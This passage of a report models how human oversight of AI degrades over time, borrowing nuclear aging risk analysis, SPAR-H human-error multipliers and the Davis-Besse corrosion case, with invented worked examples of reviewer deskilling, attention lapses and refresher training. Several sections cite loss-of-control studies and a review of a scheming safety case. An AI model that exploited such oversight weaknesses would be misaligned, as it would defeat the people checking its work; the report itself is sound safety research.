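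Failure records showed milder aging in at least one system. *Aging Study of Boiling Water Reactor Residual Heat Removal System* (Lofaro, Subudhi and colleagues, 1989) examined national failure data for the equipment that removes leftover heat after a shutdown. Failure rates rose by 8 to 17 percent a year for mechanical parts and by 0 to 3 percent for electrical ones. The system's unavailability grew two- to fourfold over 50 years, compared with nearly 300-fold for the service-water valves, though this comparison is rough because it sets a whole system against a single valve. Lofaro and colleagues thought that frequent testing and long periods on standby had probably protected the system. They also found that trends at some plants differed from the industry average, and recommended updating the calculations with each plant's own data.

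The records in their review cover only failures that somebody eventually found. Tests and inspections found about 65 percent of these, close to the 60 percent that Martón and colleagues later assumed for their feedwater valve. Another 27 percent went unnoticed until something abnormal happened during operation.

### Looking for a trend in plant records

Wolford, Atwood and Roesener, in *Aging Data Analysis and Risk Assessment Development and Demonstration Study* (1992), tried to replace expert opinion with one plant's maintenance records. They used work requests for the auxiliary feedwater system of an older pressurized water reactor to compile failure histories for pumps and valves. They then tested whether the failure rates were rising, whether similar components could share one rate, and whether an exponential, Weibull or linear model fitted the data.

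The results depended heavily on what counted as a failure. Wolford and colleagues analyzed the records under a broad and a narrow definition, and calculated core damage frequency before and after reevaluating the data. They recommended the method for extending present trends into the near future, with confidence intervals around the estimates.

Such trends are hard to detect when there are few failures. If a component fails at a constant rate, its failures come on average halfway through the record. If the rate doubles linearly over the record, they come on average 56 percent of the way through. With only ten failures, chance typically moves the average by about nine percentage points, so a test with the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect the doubling about one time in seven. Detecting it four times in five would take about 165 failures, more than a well-run plant will have for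 one type of safety valve.

A record with no significant trend is therefore weak evidence that a component isn't aging. *Challenges and Opportunities to Implement Advanced Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA) Approaches* (Brinkman, Jeon and colleagues, 2022), a paper from an International Atomic Energy Agency project, points out that analysts may read a lack of strong evidence of a trend as support for a constant failure rate when they have too few data to tell.

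### Modeling the corrosion instead of the failures

Engineers don't need to count failures if they understand what causes them. Researchers at Idaho's national engineering laboratory tried this approach on flow-accelerated corrosion in the NRC's *Incorporating Aging Effects into Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2001). In this kind of corrosion, moving water dissolves the protective layer of iron oxide inside a steel pipe. New oxide forms from the metal underneath and dissolves too, so the wall gets thinner. The rate of thinning depends on things engineers can measure, such as the water's velocity, temperature and acidity and the steel's chromium content.

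The researchers compared the pressure in the pipe, including occasional surges (the load), with the pressure that the remaining wall can withstand (the capacity). The pipe bursts when the load exceeds the capacity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe wall is 12 millimeters thick and needs 6 millimeters to survive the worst surge. If it loses half a millimeter a year, it is safe for twelve years and at risk from any such surge after that. In practice nobody knows the rate exactly. If it could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 millimeters a year, the chance that the wall is too thin stays at zero until the ninth year, then rises to 100 percent by the twentieth. A straight line fitted to the first eight years of failure data would show no aging, but an inspector with a thickness gauge could measure the thinning before the wall became unsafe.

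The Idaho researchers applied their model to a feedwater pipe at the Surry plant in Virginia, where the same section had burst in December 1986. In the model, corrosion raised the probability of core damage from loss-of-feedwater accidents by about 20 percent over ten years. But those accidents made up less than 1 percent of the plant's total core damage frequency, so the total rose by less than 0.2 percent. In a second case, where the researchers altered the Surry model to represent a different design of steam generator, corrosion also contributed about 0.2 percent. They presented both results as a test of feasibility, not as estimates of the risk from corrosion.

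The NRC study found failure-rate models, such as the linear model, incomplete for this kind of aging because they leave out much of how a complex mechanism behaves. The physical approach takes so much work that analysts can apply it only to a few carefully chosen parts, and it works only for mechanisms that researchers have already measured in the laboratory.

The analysis also gave no credit for inspections, although every US plant inspects for this corrosion. Including them would have required the probability that an inspection program misses a thinning pipe. The researchers knew only that this probability was above zero, because plants with inspection programs still reported corrosion failures. A realistic forecast would therefore have needed to account for how reliably people inspect the pipes as well as how the steel corrodes.

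### Forecasts for whole plants

Two studies from 2014 included aging in a model of an entire plant. Vrbanic and colleagues studied a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design, and described their work as one of the first attempts to include aging in a full plant-specific model. They screened the plant for parts that age, including cables and other passive parts that the original PRA left out. They calculated how much failure rates would increase at 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, then estimated the risk of severe core damage and large radioactive releases at the start, after 10 years and after 20 years, at power and during shutdown.

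The results were very sensitive to the assumed aging rates and to how much aging each maintenance action removed. Cables mattered, and maintaining them well helped. Replacing the linear failure rate with an exponential one gave slightly higher risks. Vrbanic and colleagues considered the figures only indicative, mainly because they lacked plant data for the aging rates. They did not think anyone could accurately project such risks over the longer term, and suggested using aging PRA for nearer-term forecasts and for checking whether the maintenance of particular components works.

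Poghosyan, Nitoi and Šimić (2014) had better data for their study of Armenia's nuclear plant, *Feasibility study for applicability of ageing PSA model results*. They combined the plant's failure records with those of similar reactors in Central Europe, covering 14 units. Seven types of component showed a rising failure rate and ten did not. For the remaining types, they used generic rates instead, mostly from the 1988 study.

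| Years of operation | Core damage events per million years | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 85 | 53–136 |
| 30 | 120 | 75–189 |
| 35 | 212 | 126–348 |
| 40 | 693 | 397–1,170 |
| 45 | 11,800 | 6,030–27,200 |

The last row amounts to one core damage event every 85 years. The study's text gives the increase from year 40 to year 45 as a factor of 120, but the figures in its table give about 17. The study treats only predictions of less than 15 years, roughly the length of its data, as adequate, and it drops the 45-year case from further comparison.

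Much of the jump comes from the model's assumptions. It assumed that no one would replace or modernize any significant equipment for twenty years, and several of the fitted curves were exponential. For electrical switches, the failure rate rises by about 37 percent a year, which multiplies it by more than 500 over twenty years. Poghosyan and colleagues noted that plants can easily replace electrical equipment. They also held human error probabilities constant, so the operators in the model performed as well in year 45 as in year 25, even as the equipment deteriorated.

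The study is more convincing on relative risk. The spray system cools the reactor building and an emergency water tank, and its failure probability rose 35-fold between years 25 and 45. The failure probability of the emergency cooling pumps rose only four- to sixfold, because they have more backups. By year 40, accident sequences involving spray failures accounted for 69 percent of the core damage frequency, up from 32 percent. A plant that set its maintenance priorities from a probabilistic risk assessment of its current condition would underestimate the spray system's later contribution to risk.

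### Managing plants without a long forecast

Brinkman and colleagues reported in 2022 that methods for aging PRA had long been available, but that recent users had applied them only in research and demonstrations. A full aging PRA takes even more work than an ordinary full PRA, and its advocates had not yet shown that the benefits justify the effort. Brinkman and colleagues also noted that smaller studies can help a plant decide where to spend its maintenance budget.

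Little seems to have changed by late 2026, although old reactors have become a more pressing concern. The *Status Report on Long-Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants Beyond 60 Years* (2026), from the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency, lists gaps in knowledge and recommends ways to close them. It notes that replacing a component at fixed intervals may be just as relevant as research into how it ages. According to the agency's *Long-term operation of nuclear power plants beyond 60 years*, more than 50 experts from 11 countries met in November 2025 to prioritize these gaps. The NRC has published a research strategy on metals and concrete for operation beyond 80 years. In France, the regulator, ASNR, is reviewing operation beyond 60 years, focusing on parts that can't be replaced, and planned to give its opinion at the end of 2026. Most of this work concerns materials, inspection and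 replacement, and no regulator appears to have made aging PRA a routine requirement.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting renewed licenses run for up to 40 years instead of 20. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency defended the change by saying experience shows that plant operators are "effectively detecting and resolving aging issues in a timely manner." This defense rests on how well plants find and fix problems, not on a forecast of how fast they will wear out. The proposal would also allow, but not require, plants to use risk-informed methods in their aging reviews. The commission's chairman hoped to have a final rule ready for review around the end of the year or early in 2027.

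One way plants already track decline without predicting it is to update the ordinary PRA with recent failures. Suppose a pump has failed twice in 200,000 hours, or 10 times per million hours, and then fails three times in the next 100,000. Its recent rate is 30 per million hours, but an analyst who pools the whole record gets five failures in 300,000 hours, or about 17 per million. The pooled estimate rises but lags behind the recent rate. Using only the latest data would remove most of the lag, but the estimate would then rest on just three failures.

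The other is the Maintenance Rule, section 50.65 of the NRC's regulations, which the agency issued in 1991 and which took effect in 1996. According to the NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Requirement for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance*, plants must monitor whether their maintenance remains effective, so that safety equipment can do its job and failures elsewhere don't prevent it. A plant sets performance goals for its equipment, compares them with actual performance, and takes corrective action when the equipment falls short. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule* points out that the rule prescribed no new maintenance methods and no new schedule for preventive work. The rule also doesn't require anyone to know a component's aging rate, so a plant can respond to a pump that keeps failing its tests without deciding whether the cause is age, bad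 parts or careless work.

Both approaches depend on somebody noticing the failures. If a pump will not start, the next test shows it, but tests missed many of the heat-removal failures. To manage its AI reviewers in the same way, a company would first need to be able to find the bad changes they had approved.

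## How nuclear risk analysis treats people and organizations that get worse

Reactors depend on people whose skill and attention can fade, so a nuclear model of AI oversight should begin with how analysts model those people. Most analysts keep human error probabilities constant over the years, as in the Armenian plant study, because the usual methods for estimating them don't include gradual decline.

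### From a task to an error probability

The classic method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a 1983 handbook of error probabilities for small tasks. An analyst breaks a job into steps, looks up each one and adjusts the result for conditions such as stress. For example, the handbook's probability that an operator picks the wrong display from a group of similar ones is about one in a thousand. THERP takes considerable training to use, so researchers in Idaho released a simpler method, now called SPAR-H, in 1995. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) explains where the method's numbers came from.

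SPAR-H divides human work into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting alarms to deciding what to do, and action is the pressing of the button. Under ordinary conditions, diagnosis fails one time in a hundred and action one time in a thousand. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier:

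error probability = ordinary probability × the multipliers of all eight factors

Suppose a cooling pump stops, and an operator has to recognize the problem and start the backup. The analyst rates stress as high, which doubles both probabilities, to 0.02 for diagnosis and 0.002 for action. The operator fails if either part goes wrong:

0.02 + 0.002 − (0.02 × 0.002) ≈ 0.022

That is about one failure in 45 attempts. If the operator has hardly ever practiced this emergency, a rating of "low" for training multiplies diagnosis errors by 10 and action errors by 3. If the operator is also exhausted after a long shift, both are multiplied by another 5. Diagnosis would then reach a probability of 1, or certain failure, so SPAR-H has a formula that keeps the result below 1:

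P = NF / (N(F − 1) + 1)

N is the ordinary probability and F is the product of the multipliers. With N = 0.01 and F = 2 × 10 × 5 = 100, P is about 0.50.

| Operator's condition | Diagnosis fails | Action fails | Either fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| High stress | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| High stress, little practice | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.205 |
| High stress, little practice, exhausted | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

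Each suspected cause of decline in AI oversight has a rough counterpart among the SPAR-H ratings, although SPAR-H was not designed for people who check AI systems.

| Cause of decline | Closest SPAR-H rating | Multiplier for diagnosis | Multiplier for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue from repetition | Degraded fitness for duty | 5 | 5 |
| Cost pressure, felt as haste | Barely adequate time | 10 | 10 |
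| Cost pressure, felt as bad management | Poor work processes | 2 | 5 |
| Deskilling | Low experience or training | 10 | 3 |

The multipliers rest on less evidence than their precision suggests. The tenfold penalty for low training is central to any argument about deskilling, but the closest match Boring and Blackman list in THERP is a factor of two. In 1995 the penalty was also tenfold for actions, but the developers later cut the penalty for actions to threefold, based on expert judgment. Boring and Blackman also warn that the factors may overlap and that their effects may not multiply.

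The starting values are also hard to transfer. In Anthropic's trial of approval prompts, testers missed about 83 percent of the planted dangerous commands even early in a session, while SPAR-H's starting error rate for diagnosis is 1 percent. A company could use SPAR-H's list of factors, but it would have to measure its own reviewers' error rates.

### How the estimate changes over the years

SPAR-H has no term for elapsed time. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells analysts to consider how long ago and how often an operator trained, and allows a "low" rating when people rarely rehearse a skill, even if they have been in the job for years. The method can therefore reflect deskilling, but only when an analyst changes the rating. For diagnosis, that change raises the multiplier from 1 to 10, with no intermediate value.

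Suppose an operator's real chance of a wrong diagnosis rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.1 over four years, but the analyst changes the rating only at the end. The PRA uses 0.01 throughout, although the true average is 0.055, so it understates the average error probability by a factor of 5.5.

The analyst may never change the rating, because Whaley and colleagues advise treating a factor as ordinary unless there is enough information to judge it and it clearly drives performance. This stops analysts from adding guesses to the analysis, but it also means that the analysis leaves out any decline nobody has documented. Event reports tend to mention fatigue but rarely boredom, even though Whaley and colleagues note that people's performance typically drops after about half an hour of continuous monitoring.

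The NRC has since developed a more detailed method, IDHEAS-ECA, which breaks an action into functions such as detection and decision-making. It too calculates an error probability for a particular action in a particular context. The agency also paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to examine the technical basis for how the method's factors change error probabilities. Plants deal with fading skill mostly outside the PRA, by regularly retraining and retesting licensed operators.

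Adding a second person to check an operator's work helps less than it might seem, because the two can make the same mistakes. According to Whaley and colleagues, this is likely when the checker stands beside the operator, knows and trusts them, and doesn't have to fill in a form. Under the standard formulas that SPAR-H takes from THERP, a checker who would miss 1 error in 100 when working independently misses about 15 with "moderate" dependence and about 50 with "high" dependence.

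### Adding the organization

SPAR-H groups safety culture, planning, supervision and communication under one factor, work processes, which Whaley and colleagues call a "catch-all". Researchers have tried to model these influences in more detail.

Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis (1994), in *The work process analysis model (WPAM)*, started from how a plant organizes routine work. Apostolakis described nuclear plants as "machine bureaucracies", which coordinate people through standard sequences of tasks. A repair might pass through planning, scheduling, execution and testing, so weak planning can affect repairs throughout the plant. The model takes the minimal cut sets (the smallest combinations of failures that cause an accident) from the plant's PRA and recalculates their probabilities to include organizational factors.

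For example, a careless department that plans maintenance for two backup pumps can be a common cause of failure in both. The analyst needs the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a description of the work processes and some way to rate the organization. Okrent, Grusky and colleagues (1992), who reported on the same research at the University of California, Los Angeles, were also trying to measure safety culture and had regulatory uses in mind.

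WPAM adjusts a probability to reflect the organization as it is now. In *Incorporating organizational factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) of complex socio-technical systems*, Mohaghegh, Kazemi and Mosleh (2009) also wanted to represent how the organization changes. They combined PRA with system dynamics, which simulates feedback over time, and Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of causes linked by conditional probabilities. In such a model, a few quiet years might lead managers to cut training, which raises errors until an incident alarms the managers and they restore the training. They used an example to show how the method can trace an organization's effects on risk over time.

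This is the closest the nuclear field comes to an aging model for people, and it needs a lot of data. A related framework, SoTeRiA, which Pence, Sakurahara and colleagues (2019) worked on, connects safety practices and safety culture to PRA. Researchers have used it to model a nuclear plant's training system. They took their first estimates from published literature, industry reports and regulatory standards, and designed the method so that a plant's own event records could refine those estimates.

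Risk OMT came from the Norwegian offshore industry. In the version that Vatn (2011), in *Risk_OMT*, describes, a Bayesian network represents the influences on workers, and its results feed into ordinary fault and event trees. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a platform plans its maintenance badly, and that technicians make a certain error 5 percent of the time under bad planning and 1 percent under good planning. The tree then uses

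0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.022

If an audit confirms that planning is bad, the figure rises to 0.05. The model needs a rating for each influence and a strength for each link. In *Evaluation of the Risk OMT model for maintenance work*, Gran, Bye and colleagues (2012) evaluated the model for work on major offshore equipment. Their team included the oil company now called Equinor.

No regulator appears to have required any of these models. The 2011 guidance for NRC analysts still used the single catch-all factor. *Activity based risk analysis for process plant operations* (2016) reports that about half of offshore gas leaks involved work by operations or maintenance staff, while the standard analysis still calculated leak frequency only from the amount of equipment.

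### The hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how much can depend on what these models represent poorly. A reactor vessel's head is its steel lid, and nickel-alloy nozzles pass through it to hold the control rod drives. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure, explains that the coolant and operating conditions can crack these nozzles. The coolant also contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel.

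In 2001 regulators worried mainly about cracks running around a nozzle, because pressure could then shoot the nozzle out of the reactor head. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait. The official in charge of the NRC's reactor office wrote to the agency's top manager on November 21, 2001, about an order that his staff had prepared for the plant. His memo, *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1*, also mentioned that another plant had just found a crack around a nozzle. The NRC never issued the order and let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002, about six weeks past the deadline.

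The NRC's Inspector General later concluded that the delay was due "in large part" to a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, which was consistent with one of the agency's goals, reducing unnecessary burdens on plants. The NRC called the report "seriously inaccurate and misleading". The campaign group Public Citizen, in *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy's License for Davis-Besse Reactor*, accused the company of putting production ahead of safety, and FirstEnergy's own investigation of its management reached a similar conclusion.

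When workers finally inspected the head, they found three leaking nozzles. One came loose during repairs, and beside it they found a cavity in the steel. According to the campaign group NIRS, boric acid had eaten through 6¾ inches of carbon steel and left only a stainless steel liner 3/16 of an inch thick, which had bulged under the pressure. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) puts the exposed area at about 16.5 square inches. FirstEnergy concluded that the nozzle had probably leaked for six to eight years through a lengthwise crack.

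Signs had appeared for years. Workers had seen boric acid on the head during earlier refuelings and left some of it there. Rust-colored particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors, and boric acid coated the air coolers. Staff blamed leaking flanges above the head, a familiar problem, and believed that dry acid would do little damage to hot metal. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that NRC inspectors also knew of signs of leaks and corrosion but did not recognize their importance or fully report them.

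The NRC objected that a draft of the GAO report lacked balance. A more forgiving US Energy Department review, *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, called the damage more of a "first-of-a-kind occurrence" and argued that the warnings were less obvious than those before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. This is a reasonable defense of people who failed to imagine a hole in the reactor vessel head, but a weaker one of people who saw acid and rust year after year and always found a harmless explanation. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen had described how organizations can drift toward danger in this way under pressure to save money and effort.

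### What the risk analysis found afterwards

The NRC's analysis covered the year before the discovery and included two other defects found during the long shutdown. Loose debris and unsuitable paint could have clogged the containment sump, which collects spilled coolant for reuse. Debris in the water could also have made the high-pressure pumps fail.

| What the analysis counted | Period | Added chance of core damage, per million |
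|---|---|---|
| A cracked nozzle shooting out | 6 weeks | 6 |
| A cracked nozzle shooting out | 1 year | 50 |
| All the damage to the head | 1 year | 600 |
| The sump debris alone | 1 year | 1 |
| The faulty pumps alone | 1 year | 3 |
| The head, sump and pumps together | 1 year | 6,000 |

The plant's baseline risk was 63 per million a year, so the three defects together raised it nearly a hundredfold. Different assumptions moved the estimate between about 2,000 and 30,000 per million. The sequence that contributed most was a large break in the head followed by a clogged sump that operators could not recover. With the NRC's rounded figures, its probability is

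0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.005

The separate effects of the three defects add up to about 600 per million, a tenth of their combined effect. This is partly because a clogged sump hardly matters until the head breaks, but then makes the break much more dangerous. The head-only estimate also used an older, much lower probability of sump failure, which accounts for part of the gap.

The NRC describes the case in the table's first row as comparable to the decision to keep operating. Over a full year, the nozzle risk is 50 per million, 1/120 of the estimate for everything that was actually wrong. The deferral may have been defensible given the only danger everybody was considering.

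### What an aging PRA would have shown beforehand

Nobody appears to have run an aging PRA of Davis-Besse before 2002, but later figures give a fair idea of the result. Analysts already knew about nozzle cracking, and including it at the rate the NRC later estimated would have raised the plant's estimated total risk by about 80 percent. That could have moved the reactor head, which needed inspection, up the list of parts to inspect.

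An aging model would almost certainly have missed the scale of the danger. The plant's standard risk model put a large break at 5 per million a year and sump failure at 50 per million demands. Even if the aging model had raised both a hundredfold, the sequence above would still have come to only 2.5 per million a year, about 2,000 times lower than the later estimate. There were no earlier cavities of this kind to fit a trend to. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the NRC acknowledges that it had called this type of damage unforeseen. The pump defect dated from the original design, so aging did not cause it.

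A model that credited maintenance might have given false reassurance. The analyst would have had to choose a value for maintenance effectiveness, and the plant's written program for controlling boric acid would have supported a high one. The true value depended on whether anyone cleaned the reactor head and inspected the metal underneath.

A human reliability analysis would not have shown that years of poor work had enormously raised the chance of the head breaking. If an analyst had known enough to rate the plant's work processes as poor, SPAR-H would have doubled the operators' diagnosis errors and multiplied their action errors by five. Those multipliers apply to what operators do in an emergency, so the estimated chance of the head breaking would have stayed the same. WPAM or Mohaghegh's method could in principle have linked the poor work to that chance, but only if somebody had already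 recognized how bad the work was and how a leak could turn into a hole.

In 2003 the NRC ordered plants with this type of reactor to inspect their vessel heads on a schedule based on each head's operating time and temperature, a measure that works much like effective age. The NRC did not try to use this measure to predict when a head would fail.

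## The case for modeling AI oversight as an aging barrier

The strongest case for treating human overseers of AI as an aging barrier combines the nuclear equations with recent work on AI risk and human skill. It starts from a gap in existing AI risk models, in which human oversight is a barrier whose value does not change over time.

### How AI risk models treat time

Wisakanto and colleagues go furthest toward allowing for change. They mention that controls can degrade, as well as that the AI system can change. In their method, though, an assessor gives each outcome one likelihood for the whole assessment period, which might be one year or five. To account for later changes, an organization repeats the analysis after a major model update, after somebody discovers a new way to exploit the system, or on a schedule. It can also track "Key Control Indicators", which measure whether a safeguard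 is performing as expected. A decline in a reviewer's skill would not trigger a reassessment before the next scheduled one unless the organization had chosen to measure that skill.

The likelihoods are also coarse. Most of the bands span a factor of ten, so a reviewer could go from missing 10 percent of errors to missing 24 percent without changing the result. That is a fair reason to ignore aging in a rough screening of catastrophic risks, but not when a company wants to know how many errors will get through next year.

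A quantitative study of human loss of control over AI, posted in June 2026, looks ahead to 2070 and allows for even less change. It uses a bowtie diagram, with the unwanted event in the middle, threats on the left, consequences on the right, and barriers along every path. Each barrier has a probability of failing when needed, based on expert literature. The probability is 0.55 for human overrides of AI decisions, with a range of 0.45 to 0.65. A simulation that draws from such ranges 1,000 times gives a median 12.8 percent chance of losing control, with 90 percent of results between 11.3 and 14.4 percent.

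Those ranges represent uncertainty about a number that the study treats as constant between now and 2070. Multiplying out the study's central values gives about 12.4 percent. If all 17 barriers on the left side became 10 percent more likely to fail (from 0.50 to 0.55, for instance), the result would be about 16.3 percent, above the top of the published range.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, isolate the quantity that an aging model would change. Their formula for the expected loss per decision is

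expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the AI system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. Oversight belongs in P(H | F, A), because a reviewer who catches a failure prevents the harm.

In their worked example, a lender's AI system handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3 percent of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With minimal oversight, 85 percent of failures cause harm and the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. When people must review all approvals above $10,000, they catch 85 percent of the failures, and the loss falls to $225,000.

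The remaining 15 percent depends on the automation level but not on time. If the reviewers' skill faded until they missed 30 percent of failures, the monthly loss would double to $450,000 under the same automation policy. Srivastava and Sah do include people's ability to override the system in A, but A equals the highest of three components: who makes the decision, how quickly anyone detects a failure, and override ability. When a human approves what the system proposes, decision authority alone puts A at 0.5, so override ability could decline a good deal before A changed.

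The example also shows that an aging model might change some decisions very little. Review costs the lender $100,000 a month and would pay for itself until reviewers missed about 78 percent of failures. Aging would rarely justify abandoning review, but a lender that ignored aging could badly overestimate how much protection review provides.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to authorize an AI system. Each piece of evidence has an expiry date, and a change to the system invalidates the evidence that depends on it. A company may credit a safeguard only if tests show that it works under realistic failures. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has validated the method empirically. An aging model could help justify the choice of expiry dates.

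### Translating the nuclear terms

The closest thing to a maintenance model for people who check AI work comes from Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. They treat the ability to detect a particular kind of error without the usual automated checker as a stock that shrinks unless practice replenishes it:

next period's skill = q × this period's skill + what practice and training add

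Here q is the share of skill that survives from one period to the next. Gan and Gan use the stock mainly to set a skill floor, but their accounting resembles that of nuclear aging models, and most of the nuclear terms have a plausible counterpart in AI oversight. The translation below was constructed for this report and is not an established scheme.

| Nuclear term | Counterpart in AI oversight | Example |
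|---|---|---|
| Effective age (w) | The time without practice that would explain a reviewer's present skill | A reviewer with ten years in the job may have an effective age of six months |
| Aging factor (α) | Deskilling | The reviewer misses three more errors in a hundred for each quarter of effective age |
| Maintenance and its effectiveness (ε) | Refresher practice and the share of lost skill it restores | A week of reviewing code without AI help |
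| Tests and their efficiency (η) | Seeded errors and the share of weaknesses they can reveal | A known security flaw in otherwise verified code |
| Repair | Retraining or reassigning a reviewer who fails a test | A month of supervised review |
| Downtime | Hours that training and tests take from review | A backlog during refresher week |
| Replacement | Staff turnover | A new hire takes over from a veteran |

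Refresher training is the easiest part of oversight to match to the nuclear model, where it corresponds to maintenance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, already calls for "long-term capability maintenance" of human overseers. The nuclear model adds a number for how much each round of maintenance achieves. An employer who records only that staff attended a course is like a plant operator who knows when a crew visited a valve but not what the crew fixed.

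Seeded errors correspond to tests and, like tests, miss some kinds of failure. If every planted error is a simple coding slip, a reviewer who can no longer recognize a dangerous design will pass every test until the employer raises η by planting different kinds of errors. Unlike a valve, a reviewer may also learn from a test by seeing the answers afterward.

Cost pressure acts through several terms at once, so it has no single nuclear counterpart. A manager who needs to save money can postpone refreshers, which lengthens the intervals, or shorten them and reuse old test cases, which lowers ε and η. The manager can also give each reviewer more to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for an expert to understand.

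Good performance by an AI can weaken human oversight, just as budget cuts can. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The review describes how teams first give AI low-risk work such as unit tests, then grant it more autonomy and check it less as it builds a record of good work. It considers this a predictable pattern that organizations must actively resist. That predictability offers some support for an aging model, though the direction of a decline is much easier to know than its speed.

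Loss of attention needs a term of its own, because attention fades and recovers much faster than skill and a single effective age can't track both. If s is the chance that a reviewer lacks the skill to spot an error and a is the chance that the reviewer isn't really looking, and the two are independent, then

miss rate = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − a)

Training mainly lowers *s*. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that write, defend and attack software, people become complacent when they oversee a system that is usually right. It cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that this complacency affects experts as well as novices and resists training. Rest might cure fatigue but not complacency, so even *a* may need to be split into a part that recovers overnight and a part that doesn't.

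The aging model fits oversight least well when reviewers are replaced. A new valve starts with an effective age of zero, but a new reviewer may have learned the job with AI help from the first day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that such people may never develop the basic skills they need to become experts. The usual refresher training might not help them, because it restores skills they would never have had. Newcomers would need their own starting miss rate in the model, and probably their own training program.

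### An invented review team

Suppose ten serious errors a year reach a team of reviewers. The reviewers miss 10 percent of them at first, and this rate rises by 3 percentage points with each quarter of effective age. They take a refresher with ε = 0.6 once a year. These numbers are invented, and the example initially leaves out attention and turnover.

A static model uses the starting value forever:

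10 errors × 0.10 = 1.0 missed error a year

The aging model needs the team's average effective age. If each refresher restores 60 percent of all the skill the reviewers have lost, including losses that earlier refreshers left behind, their age settles as it does under proportional age setback. With a refresher every four quarters, the formula M(2 − ε)/(2ε) gives

4 × 1.4 / 1.2 ≈ 4.67 quarters

The average miss rate is then 10 + 3 × 4.67 = 24 percent, or 2.4 missed errors a year. If the company holds refreshers every two years instead, the settled age doubles to 9.33 quarters and the team misses 3.8 errors a year.

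Alternatively, each refresher may act only on the skill lost since the last one, restoring 60 percent of it, as under proportional age reduction. The other 40 percent is then lost for good. After five yearly refreshers, the average age over the following year is 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 10 quarters, and the team misses 4.0 errors.

| Year | Static model | Refreshers can restore old losses | Refreshers restore only recent losses |
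|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 6.4 |

The straight line can't continue past a miss rate of 100 percent, and it would probably flatten well before that, since even people with little practice catch some errors. The later figures in the last column are therefore the least reliable.

Cuts to training compound each other. If old losses are recoverable, holding refreshers every two years adds 1.4 missed errors a year, and keeping them yearly but lowering ε to 0.4 adds 1.0. Doing both adds 3.4, because a weak refresher leaves more of the loss unrepaired and the team waits longer for the next one. A finance department that estimated and approved the two cuts separately would underestimate the added errors by almost a third.

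Lapses in attention add to the missed errors. Suppose the settled team, with its 24 percent miss rate, is also not looking 15 percent of the time. The combined miss rate is 1 − 0.76 × 0.85, or about 35 percent, and missed errors rise from 2.4 to 3.5 a year. If the AI then produces twice as much work with twice as many errors, the team misses 7.1 a year. If the extra load also doubles the lapses to 30 percent, it misses 9.4. Only that last increase of 2.3 comes from a weaker barrier, which the company can see if its model keeps the terms separate.

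The same example shows why a company shouldn't count on turnover to restore oversight. Suppose newcomers trained alongside AI start out missing 25 percent of errors, already slightly more than the 24 percent at which the veterans settle. An analyst who treated new hires as "good as new" would assume they miss 10 percent, and might wrongly conclude that the company could improve its oversight by encouraging experienced reviewers to leave.

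### What a refresher restores

By the sixth year, the two aging models differ by 1.6 missed errors a year, which is more than the static estimate. The whole difference comes from whether a refresher can restore skills that earlier refreshers did not.

Either answer is plausible. If reviewers gradually lose their general habit of reading code closely, each week of unaided practice might restore some of it. But if every refresher covers common bugs and none covers rare failures in old systems, reviewers would recover the first skill each year and keep losing the second. Gan and Gan's model implies the more hopeful answer. If 90 percent of skill survives each period and training adds the same amount every time, the stock of skill settles at ten times that amount. This result depends on their assumption that training adds to a single stock of skill, which would not hold for reviewers whose refreshers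 leave out rare failures.

A company could test this, but yearly results would be slow to distinguish the two models. They predict identical scores after the first refresher. After the second, reviewers would miss about 17 percent of errors under one model and 20 percent under the other. Telling those rates apart reliably would take well over a thousand seeded errors. The gap becomes easy to see only after four or five years.

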